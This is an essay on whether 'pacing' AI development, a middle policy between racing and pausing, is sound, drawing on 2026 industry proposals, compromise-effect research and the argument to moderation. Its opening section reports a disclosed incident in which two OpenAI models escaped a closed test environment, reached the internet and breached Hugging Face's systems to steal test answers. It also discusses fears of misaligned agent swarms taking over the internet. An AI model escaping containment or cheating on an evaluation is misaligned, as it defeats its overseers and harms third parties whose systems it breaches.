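# When Is Splitting the Difference Between AI Risk Positions a Sound Decision?

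## The choice between pausing, racing and something between

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, and each generation can do more than the last. Some people want this development to stop, at least for now, while others want it to go as fast as possible. Many policies lie between the two. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of several of these companies have publicly supported one of them, which its supporters call pacing.

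People on all sides use these terms loosely, so this section defines them first. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as competition and resources allow. A middle policy restrains development more than racing does and less than a pause does. Pacing is a middle policy that slows the advance of capabilities without halting it. A midpoint is a middle policy that somebody reached by averaging two positions and that has no other justification. A middle policy can be right, but only for reasons other than its position between the two.

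Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. By 2026 the first half of that loop was ordinary office practice. Fudan University, summarising a document from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's own repositories at over 80% as of May 2026. Before early 2025 the share was in single digits. (Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, so this doesn't mean that research runs five times faster.)

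The worry is that if better models speed up the development of their successors, people will have less time to study each model before the next one arrives. That matters more because models don't always behave as their makers intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

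### Who wants a stop, who wants speed

Those who want a stop mostly agree that AI could do a great deal of good. They think that nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people, and that nobody gets a second try. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is the oldest organization that holds this view. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints a reply from MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Experts disagree, Soares wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. His argument doesn't require settling which experts are right or averaging their estimates, because both estimates are high enough to close a bridge.

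PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, asks governments for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general systems until their makers know how to build them safely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further and wants companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He argues that the driver should stop, because slowing to 50 would not help much.

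Others support a pause as a first step. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The "pause" end of the scale therefore includes several policies, and Lifland's would become a middle policy under those conditions.

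At the other end, accelerationists (people who want AI sooner) argue from the harm that delay would do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, isn't an accelerationist, but he gives their main reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people would die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved.

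Rivalry is another reason for speed, separate from the argument about cures. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and companies reason about each other in the same way. Someone who believes AI is extremely dangerous may still race because they think somebody worse will otherwise get there first.

Fear of concentrated power also affects the choice. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the statements that technology executives published within a few days of each other that July. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models, which anyone can download and run, give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future that a few companies and governments control. Neither asked for maximum speed as such, but both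 arguments weigh against giving anyone the power to slow or stop AI development.

Stoppers think the probability of disaster is high, racers think it is low and moderates put it somewhere between, but the camps also disagree about what can change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Soares thinks that ordinary security measures are futile once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI weekly, points out how heavily Amodei's strategy depends on the belief that care can reduce the risk. He describes the strategy as operational excellence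 plus a moderate amount of caution, and considers Anthropic's standard of care badly inadequate. Slowing down to take more care is worthwhile if care reduces the risk, but otherwise it only delays the same outcome.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". When Mowshowitz reprinted it, it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A little under half came from Anthropic employees. The signers argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need the option to slow down, but competition keeps each company and country from doing so alone, and the tools for doing so together don't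 exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signers asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, but didn't ask anyone to use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some did want the option of one, though. Two signers at OpenAI held different views on stopping. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on development, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever.

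In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He presented this as a continuation of Anthropic's founding strategy, arguing that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that "we have sought a middle way". He had opposed slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that he had seen in the Hugging Face incident what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet, and that an extra year or two for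 alignment research (the work of making models behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that somebody independent can verify what the company promises. Banks already live with supervisors of this kind. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
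3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf was less enthusiastic, objecting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an industry shouldn't police itself, however sincere its executives. Parekh (2026), in the technology business newsletter *AI*, recounts that Huang also dissented, for other reasons, and that Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

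The second essay, on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Lifland and Parekh set out between them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
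3. Embedded evaluators become compulsory for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. An agency stops companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth option is the new one. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range. At the mild end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the far end, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two ends. After a company finishes training a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a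 qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Capabilities research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. This is why Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a delay of months in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, whereas Amodei had hoped for a year or two.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait, 14 days, during which a new model may still do safety and security work. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier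 models. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Its essay proposed shared limits on capability, but Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in it.

A pause of that sort, by one company on one model, is still pacing. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that his fog metaphor had been too generous, since the car was slowing from 90 to 85.

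### What pacing would mean in practice

Amid this agreement, the policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Opponents can therefore attack supporters for things those supporters don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that wouldn't arrive.

Proposals for controlling the pace of AI differ. In their letter, the employees ask for the means to slow down later, while Amodei wants to slow down now. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability appear in a given jurisdiction. Leicht describes a dial that is turned up when security and institutions are keeping up and down when they aren't. He dislikes a pause because he expects the country that halts to resume later in a worse position. He also thinks a techno-optimist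 could reasonably favour pacing, because the most likely cause of a drastic government crackdown is AI that moves too fast for politicians to tolerate.

Leicht sorts the possible mechanisms into three types, and wants all of them, in sequence:

| Type | How it slows development | Where it appears in the 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Input limits | Companies put fewer resources, chiefly computing power, into improving AI | Lifland prefers caps on computing power for AI research |
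| Safety gates | A model must meet a safety standard before development goes further | Amodei's fifth principle |
| Speed limits | Only so much progress may happen in a given time | Amodei's waiting period |

The halfway point between racing and stopping depends on which of several scales is used. Halving the computing power used for research, for example, may not halve the speed of progress. A safety gate has no fixed place on a scale of speed, because it might not delay a careful company but could stop a careless one for years. Two people who both support "something in the middle" may have in mind policies that differ from each other more than either differs from one of the extremes.

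### Three things people split

Even if everyone agreed on what pacing meant, "splitting the difference" would still be confusing because it can refer to an estimate, an action or a settlement.

An estimate is a view about how the world is or will be, such as the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. If we put one of Soares's two groups of experts near 11% and the other at 90%, the average is about 50%. An action is something one does, here the amount of restraint that a company or government imposes. A settlement is an arrangement that rival parties will accept. The employees' letter is the nearest thing to a settlement so far. Carroll and viemccoy both signed it, which shows that both found it acceptable, but not what speed would be right.

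A midpoint that is good in one of these senses can be bad in another. Suppose two engineers are forecasting the next flood in a valley. One expects the water to reach two metres and the other six, and there is no way to tell which of them is right. Four metres is a reasonable estimate because it will be off by two metres, whereas the wrong engineer's forecast will be off by four. But a four-metre wall is a poor choice. It is higher than a two-metre flood requires and too low to stop a six-metre one, so it gives the same protection as a two-metre wall at twice the price.

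Expected value puts a figure on this. To find the expected value of an action, take each outcome it might have, multiply the outcome's value by its probability, and add up the results. Say that a wall costs 5 for each metre of height, that a flood which tops it does 100 of damage, and that each engineer has an even chance of being right:

Four-metre wall: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−20 − 100) = −70

Six-metre wall: 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × (−30) = −30

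The two-metre wall comes out at −60, so the midpoint is the worst wall of the three. The midpoint isn't the best choice at any probability of the high flood. The two-metre wall is best when that probability is below one in five, and the six-metre wall is best when it is above.

But suppose the valley has two villages, and one refuses to pay for a wall higher than four metres while the other refuses to pay for a lower one. A four-metre wall is then the only one that will be built. Without a wall, either flood does 100 of damage, so the four-metre wall's −70 is better than the −100 from building nothing. The wall is therefore a good settlement between the villages, even though it would be a poor choice for anyone free to pick another height.

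None of this proves that middle policies on AI are bad. The example has only two possible floods, of very different heights. If floods could be any height, with higher ones rarer, a middling wall could easily be the best one. Whether AI is more like the first valley or the second depends on facts about AI, not on whether a policy is called "moderate".

Someone judging a middle policy on AI can work through these checks in order:

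- Look at who drew up the list of options, since people choose a thing more often when it stands between two others.
- Ask whether lying between two opinions is evidence of anything, which depends on whether the two err in opposite directions.
- Combine the conflicting probabilities by a stated rule first, and choose a policy afterwards.
- Work out whether half the restraint brings half the safety, or hardly any until the restraint passes some threshold.
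- Compare the policy with formal models of when to build advanced AI, which weigh the cost of waiting against the risk that waiting removes.
- Allow for rivals who keep going while one company or country slows down.
- Set the midpoint beside a policy that fixes in advance which evidence will make it stricter or looser, as the companies' own responsible scaling policies try to do.
- If the middle is the price of an agreement, compare it with what would happen without one.

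## Check whether the list of options makes the middle look good

People usually discuss pacing as the middle option between racing and a pause, and that position alone may make them like it. In experiments, people choose an option more often when it is in the middle of a set than when it is at one end. Marketing researchers call this the compromise effect. They have studied it mostly with consumer goods, because an experimenter can change which goods are on the list without changing the goods themselves.

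### Televisions, batteries and cameras

The name comes from Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, who asked 372 business students to choose among products that differed in two respects. For televisions, these were price and picture quality. The lists all had a $350 television with a picture score of 85 and a $299 one with a score of 80. One list added a $503 television scoring 100, so that the $350 one stood in the middle. Another added a $146 television scoring 65, which put the $299 one in the middle instead. He did much the same with other products:

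| Product | Share choosing it when it was in the middle | Share when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| $350 television | 51% | 43% |
| $299 television | 48% | 23% |
| Calculator with 16 functions | 48% | 26% |
| Apartment six miles away | 66% | 50% |

Over 11 comparisons of this kind, the middle position was worth 17.5 percentage points on average, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. A few products barely moved or went the wrong way. (45% of students chose a 24-function calculator when it was in the middle, and 47% when it was at one of the ends.)

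In his oddest result, students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corroding, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. With only those two listed, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. Other students also saw a 10-hour battery that never corroded, marked as unavailable. This put the 12-hour battery in the middle, and 66% chose it. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours, with a 6% chance of corroding, the 14-hour battery was in the middle, and only 40% chose the 12-hour one. Listing a complete halt to AI may likewise make pacing more appealing, even to people who think a halt could never happen. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, but including it still makes pacing a middle option.

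In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky reported 22 more experiments, using real product descriptions from a shopping catalogue. In the best known, 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras, a basic one at $170 and a better one at $240, and split evenly. Another 115 people were also offered a third, top-of-the-range camera at $470. Of these, 22% chose the basic camera, 57% the $240 one and 21% the most expensive.

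These figures break a rule that most theories of choice share, called regularity. It holds that adding an option to a list can never raise the share of people who choose one of the options already there. If *x* is the basic camera, *y* the $240 one and *z* the expensive one, then:

share choosing *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*} ≤ share choosing *y* from {*x*, *y*}

Anyone with a settled ranking who picks *y* from three cameras prefers it to *x*, so they would also pick it from two. If all buyers had settled rankings, adding a third camera could lower *y*'s share but not raise it, yet it rose from 50% to 57%.

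Seven points is only about one standard error with groups of this size, so chance could account for it. Simonson and Tversky based their claim on a different, much more secure comparison. Among people who took one of the two original cameras, the share who took the $240 one rose from 50% to 72%. If people were choosing by settled rankings, that share should have fallen, because people who buy a $470 camera care about quality, and most of them would presumably have bought the $240 one if the $470 one weren't available. If all of them would have, the result should have been 50% for the basic camera, 29% for the middle one and 21% for the expensive one. Instead, the basic camera lost more than half its buyers when the $470 camera was added.

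### Why people go for the middle

Simonson and Tversky explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. They suppose that people compare the options with each other and give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size. Suppose each camera is one step better and one step more expensive than the one below it, and disadvantages count double. In a pair of neighbouring cameras, each has one advantage (+1) and one disadvantage (−2), so both score −1 and tie. In a set of three, the middle camera scores −1 against each neighbour, for a total of −2. Each end camera scores −1 against the middle one and −2 against the other end, where it has two steps of advantage (+2) and two of disadvantage (−4), for a total of −3. The middle camera therefore wins in the set of three, though it tied with each neighbour in a pair.

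People don't always avoid both extremes equally. When people were offered a $40 Emerson cassette player or a $150 Sony, they split 51 to 49. When Simonson and Tversky added a $65 Sony, the Emerson's share dropped to 9%, while 43% still chose the $150 Sony. They guessed that people avoid the low end of whatever matters most to them, which here was quality. If that carries over to AI, adding pacing to the list might turn safety-minded people against racing without making them less willing to stop.

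Simonson thought people look for reasons to justify their choices. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more has no good argument for either end, but can always argue that the middle has some of both. If so, people should favour the middle more when others will judge them. To test this, he told some students that their choices would stay confidential and others that the class would evaluate their choices by name. In a pilot with 147 students, those who expected an audience favoured the middle significantly more. In the main study, the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant.

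He then asked 100 psychology students how a class would react to each choice. They thought a middle choice was less likely to draw criticism but no easier to justify. They also criticized people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity". When 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing, those who settled on the middle usually talked for longer and were more likely to call the decision difficult. So the effect also occurs in people who have thought about a question and still can't decide, and laziness alone doesn't explain it. Many legislators faced with AI must be in that position. For them, the middle policy probably draws the least criticism when they choose it, but it may not do the least harm.

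### How strong the effect is

Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, measured how strongly people favour the middle options in a list. Each of their 550 participants saw a series of gambles, such as a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50. Each gamble came with a list of seven alternatives, in this case sure sums from $57.00 down to $53.60, and participants marked the row at which the gamble became the better deal. The five sums between the top and bottom rows differed across participants, and the points at which participants switched to the gamble moved towards whichever sum was in the middle. The researchers estimated that being in the middle rows rather than at the ends was worth 17–23% of the gambles' monetary value.

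This may be too high, because the computer filled in the other rows once a participant had marked the switching point, which could itself have encouraged people to aim for the middle. Most of the gambles were also hypothetical, though the results held for those played for real money. Herne (1999) also found that the effect persists when people gamble for real money. Beauchamp and colleagues changed people's choices by altering only the spacing between the two ends of the list, which should worry anyone reading a list of policy options.

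*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and found a robust tendency to choose middle options significantly more often than others. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment, by up to three times the average. It was weaker when people had to trade off price against quality. It was stronger when the options differed in more than two respects, when the differences weren't expressed in numbers, and when the products were useful rather than enjoyable. AI policies differ in many respects, few of which can be expressed in numbers, so this evidence suggests the effect may be strong when people choose among them.

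An earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), covered 83 cases from 13 studies and also examined whether middle options gain absolute share, which regularity forbids. On average they do, especially for durable goods, but the gain is more likely when experimenters compare two sets of three options than when they add a third option to a pair, and only adding an option tests regularity directly. Students behaved no differently from other people, but age may matter. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes unpublished work by Aimee Drolet and Reid Hastie, who gave nearly 200 people three choices with three options each. Young adults took the middle option 41% of the time, not much more than the third expected from random picking, while older people took it nearly 61% of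 the time.

The effect can weaken or reverse. Simonson and Tversky found that it is weaker in people with firm preferences. *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict* (Levav, Kivetz and Cho, 2010) reports that people leaned towards the middle when options differed in things they want, such as days of sunshine on a holiday, but tended to take one of the ends when options differed in things they want to avoid, such as days of rain. Its explanation is that two moderate losses can feel worse than one large loss. In the AI debate, one camp mostly talks about the danger of a machine takeover, and the other about the dangers of untreated disease and Chinese dominance. Someone who sees the choice as one between dangers may well recoil from a policy that offers some of each.

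An option can also look moderate without being in the middle. In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, Chernev (2004) gave 360 students products rated on two matching scales. When none of the products had equal ratings, 44.4% chose the middle one. When a product at one end of the list had equal ratings, say 60 and 60 where the others had 70 and 50 or 80 and 40, most students chose that one, and the middle one's share fell to 21.1%. A policy may benefit in the same way if its supporters say it gives equal weight to safety and progress, wherever it stands between racing and stopping.

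The length of the list matters too. In nine studies with 9,671 people, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that longer lists lead people to choose objectively more extreme options. A long list tends to have several options near each end, so each one seems less extreme. Someone who wants a five-year pause to look ordinary could list it with a ten-year pause and a permanent ban.

It is less certain how much of this holds outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* raises this doubt about a close relative of the compromise effect, in which adding a plainly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular. Nearly all the demonstrations described each product with just two numbers. The paper's authors knew of only five that used anything closer to what a shopper sees. A shopper can look at a television's picture instead of reading a score for it.

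Kaisa Herne's *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) tested both kinds of added option on choices between policies and found that they can shift those choices too. Kelman and colleagues (1996) reported similar effects in legal judgments. None of these experiments concerned AI. It is fairly safe to infer that the list of options has some influence on choices between AI policies, but a figure such as 17.5 points was measured on calculators and televisions and can't be assumed to hold for them.

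### When the middle is informative

Economists have a good reply to much of this. Birger Wernerfelt argued in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995) that choosing the middle can be rational if the list carries information. Suppose a woman is buying her first sleeping bag. She can't make sense of the temperature ratings, but she knows she feels the cold about as much as most people do. Shops stock what sells, so the middle bag probably suits a typical customer like her, and it is a sensible choice. If the shop also stocked a much warmer bag, she could infer that campers need more warmth than she had supposed, and might reasonably choose a warmer one.

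Emir Kamenica developed the idea into a model of a whole market in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008). His model also shows how a seller can abuse it. If buyers read the shelves in this way, it can pay to stock an expensive model that hardly anyone will buy, because the next one down then looks normal. Simonson and Tversky tell of a kitchen shop, Williams-Sonoma, that sold a bread maker for $275 and later added a bigger one for $429. Few people bought the bigger one, but sales of the $275 machine almost doubled. (As far as they knew, the shop hadn't planned it.)

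The information a list gives about the market can't fully explain the effect. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment with people who had first looked through five cameras, including all three from the original test. These people knew what was on the market whichever list they then chose from, but the effect still appeared. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, found something similar in seven studies where people estimated an unknown quantity by adjusting a number up or down. People were less willing to adjust by a given amount when it was close to the largest adjustment allowed, even though that limit had nothing to do with the right answer.

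Even so, the sleeping bag buyer is right to trust the range on the shelf, because the shop knows what campers buy and loses money on bags that nobody wants, and she has reason to think she is typical. None of this holds for AI policy. Whoever writes "race, pace or stop" loses nothing by putting an unpopular option at either end, and usually has a favourite already. Sleeping bags come in a range because people differ in how cold they get, but the right amount of restraint on AI depends mainly on how dangerous AI is, which is the same for everybody. So a typical person has no more reason than anyone else to expect the middle policy to fit.

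Another defence doesn't need an informed author. In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) treat a person with two conflicting aims as if two people were bargaining. Each goes down their own ranking, one place at a time, until they reach an option that both have accepted. With the three cameras, a bargainer who cares only about price starts from the basic one, and a bargainer who cares only about quality starts from the expensive one. Both accept the $240 camera at the second step. With two cameras, both bargainers have accepted both cameras by the second step, so neither camera wins. This makes sense of the behaviour but hardly makes the middle safe to trust, because the procedure uses only the order of the options. Adding an option at one end can therefore change the winner, however bad that option is.

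### Johnson's three options on Vietnam

A list can steer people even when every option on it is a serious one. In November 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had a group of officials under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, draw up courses of action for the war in Vietnam. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record the three that they arrived at:

- Option A was to carry on as before, with reprisals when the other side attacked.
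- Option B was to bomb North Vietnam hard and fast until it gave in.
- Option C was to bomb it too, but step by step, while keeping a way open for talks.

C was the moderate choice on this list, and Bundy favoured it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff really did want something close to B, so nobody had to invent an outlandish alternative to make C look moderate. The problem was that the final list had no option for getting out. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had argued at length that October for seeking a political settlement, and early drafts had considered what the United States might settle for if it couldn't win.

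If the list had included withdrawal, the four options in increasing order of force would have been withdrawal, A, C and B. Carrying on as before (A) would no longer have been the least forceful option, and gradual bombing (C) would have been the second most forceful. On December 1, Johnson approved a month of limited action along the lines of A and accepted in principle a second phase along the lines of C. Sustained bombing of the North began the following March, and the first American combat battalions landed that month.

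None of this proves that Johnson leaned towards C because of its position, since he had other reasons to avoid both a quick defeat and a war with China. But an adviser who wanted him to choose C would have had little reason to arrange the options differently.

### The "pragmatic middle ground" of 2023

Three years before the pacing letter, people in AI safety argued over a list of options. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, was promoting responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise certain safety measures before they move on to more capable models. ARC called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Connor Leahy, who ran a small AI company called Conjecture, was one of the few people in the field who publicly called for a halt. He and Gabe attacked this description in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

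The two complained that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would stop, but publicly supported something milder because a stop seemed infeasible. This made those who did call for a stop look like a fringe, and the two called their colleagues' silence lying. They wrote that Amodei had used responsible scaling to present a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position, and that people who wanted to race then used this framing against them in meetings.

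Most of the discussion that followed was about the word "lying." One commenter, Daniel, replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the companies and funders concerned believed in a stop at all. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for deceit. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and a particular target of the post, published his own view the same day. He supported responsible scaling, but also wrote that if the world were united on reducing catastrophic risk, a long, enforced global pause could reduce it much further.

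Daniel was right about the minimum wage, but his reply doesn't address the label "middle ground". ARC also called its approach "pragmatic", which readers can check, since companies might adopt these policies soon and might not agree to a moratorium. Whether the approach is a "middle ground" depends on which two alternatives ARC chose to mention on either side. Responsible scaling is somewhere in the middle of a scale that runs from no rules to a total ban. Another possible scale is the risk of death that the public accepts from a technology. Leahy and Gabe put the chance that AI kills everyone, if nobody stops it, at more than 10%. Anyone who agrees and still wants development to continue is far out at one end of that second scale, which is Soares's point about the bridge. One commenter therefore thought that stopping was the moderate position.

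The same commenter suggested that Leahy and Gabe might be useful as a radical flank, a term from the study of social movements for a faction more extreme than the rest. A radical flank may raise or lower support for the moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), with 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, although the description of them hadn't changed.

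The effect resembles that of the $470 camera, except that radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced it and radical demands alone did not. If that holds for AI, people who ask for a halt in essays and petitions do little to make pacing more popular, and those who hope to benefit from a radical flank may be disappointed. Asking for more than one wants in order to shift a final deal is a bargaining tactic, and works differently. Leahy and Gabe worried instead that moderates were reducing support for the radicals. The experiments can't settle that, because they measured support for the moderates.

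### Change the list and choose again

The obvious remedy is to do to oneself what Simonson did to his students, and see whether the preference survives a different list. It is easy to write lists of AI policies on which almost anything is the moderate choice:

| Options on the list | The one in the middle |
|---|---|
| Racing with public subsidies, racing as now, pacing | Racing as now |
| Racing, pacing, a pause | Pacing |
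| Pacing, a pause until there is a treaty, a permanent ban | A pause until there is a treaty |

The test works best on two options that appear on both lists. For example, the waiting period for new models is 14 days at Anthropic and at least 60 in Amodei's outline for a law. One list could offer no wait, 14 days and 60 days, and another could offer 14 days, 60 days and a year. Someone who picks 14 days from the first list and 60 from the second has reversed their preference between the two, although only the third option changed. A person with a view on how long testers need to examine a model would rank 14 and 60 days the same way both times.

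Switching to a newly added option is sensible if it is better than the old ones. Switching from one old option to another when a new one is added is suspicious, but even that can be reasonable if the chooser learned something from the new option. For instance, "a year" may be on the list because testers have said they need a year. Their reason would matter just as much if "a year" were taken off the list.

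This test is hard to run alone, because anyone who reads the second list will remember the first. Simonson and Tversky avoided the problem by giving different lists to different people, and a ministry or company board could do the same with its staff at almost no cost. One list could also include a policy marked as unavailable, as with the batteries. If support for pacing rises when the list includes a ban that everyone agrees is impossible, some of that support comes from how the options were presented.

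Amodei's argument passes this check better than his slogan of a "middle way" does. His case for pacing over racing rests on the time that alignment researchers would gain, so it still stands if a pause is taken off the list. Removing racing likewise doesn't affect his reasons for preferring pacing to a pause. Each of these reasons may be wrong, but none depends on what else is on the list. The slogan does depend on the other options, and it can be dropped without weakening the argument.

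Passing the test shows that a preference doesn't come from the list, but the preference may still be wrong. If a preference fails, a possible remedy is to judge each option separately, without comparing it to the others. Simonson and Tversky hypothesize that people may choose more consistently this way. For pacing, that would mean writing down how many months it would gain, what researchers would do with them and what the downsides of the delay would be, without mentioning racing or a pause.

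## Check whether lying between two views is evidence of anything

Someone who still prefers pacing when the list of options changes may have reached that preference through a bad inference. They may have heard that one group of experts expects disaster and another doesn't, and concluded that the truth is probably somewhere in between. Philosophers call this the argument to moderation and count it as a fallacy. Yet statisticians often recommend averaging people's estimates. Both have a point, because the value of an average depends on how the estimates are wrong, which we can't tell just from the fact that people disagree.

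### The argument to moderation

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Some people want to stop AI development, and others want to race.
2. Pacing lies between stopping and racing.
3. When two sides oppose each other, the right answer lies between them.
4. Therefore, pacing is right.

Premises 1 and 2 are true, but premise 3 is false. If one person says the daytime sky is blue and another says it is yellow, that doesn't make it green. Medical researchers found that smoking is harmful, tobacco companies denied it, and the researchers were right. Two sides can also both be wrong in the same direction.

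Even if premise 3 were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A law that allowed one new model per decade and a law that delayed each model by an afternoon would both lie between stopping and racing, but they can't both be right. Besides, racing and a complete halt are the two ends of the scale, so every amount of restraint falls within that range. Saying that the right amount does is as uninformative as saying that a probability is somewhere from 0 to 100%.

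Insisting on the exact midpoint to rescue the argument makes the answer depend on what people happen to ask for. Suppose Bob wants $800 for his computer, which is its market value, and Alice offers $1. The midpoint is $400.50. If Alice had offered $200, it would have been $500. Similarly, campaigners could move the midpoint on AI by demanding a permanent ban instead of a pause, without learning anything new about AI.

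A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A critic who calls pacing "just splitting the difference" has removed at most one reason for it. The critic would still have to answer Amodei's main reason, that alignment researchers need more time.

### Aristotle's mean and the false dilemma

People who praise moderation sometimes appeal to Aristotle, who held that a virtue is a mean between two vices, as courage is between cowardice and rashness. But Aristotle explains in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that he doesn't mean the arithmetical middle. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer won't necessarily order six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The mean can also be closer to one vice than the other, as courage is more like rashness than like cowardice. And some things, such as theft and murder, have no right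 amount.

Aristotle also reasons in the opposite order from the argument to moderation, which starts with two positions people hold and derives the right amount from them. He starts with the right amount, which a sensible person finds by looking at the particular case, and calls anything more an excess and anything less a deficiency. The right amount then lies between too much and too little by definition, which doesn't help anyone find it. One can read Amodei's "middle way" like this, as a summary of his arguments against both extremes.

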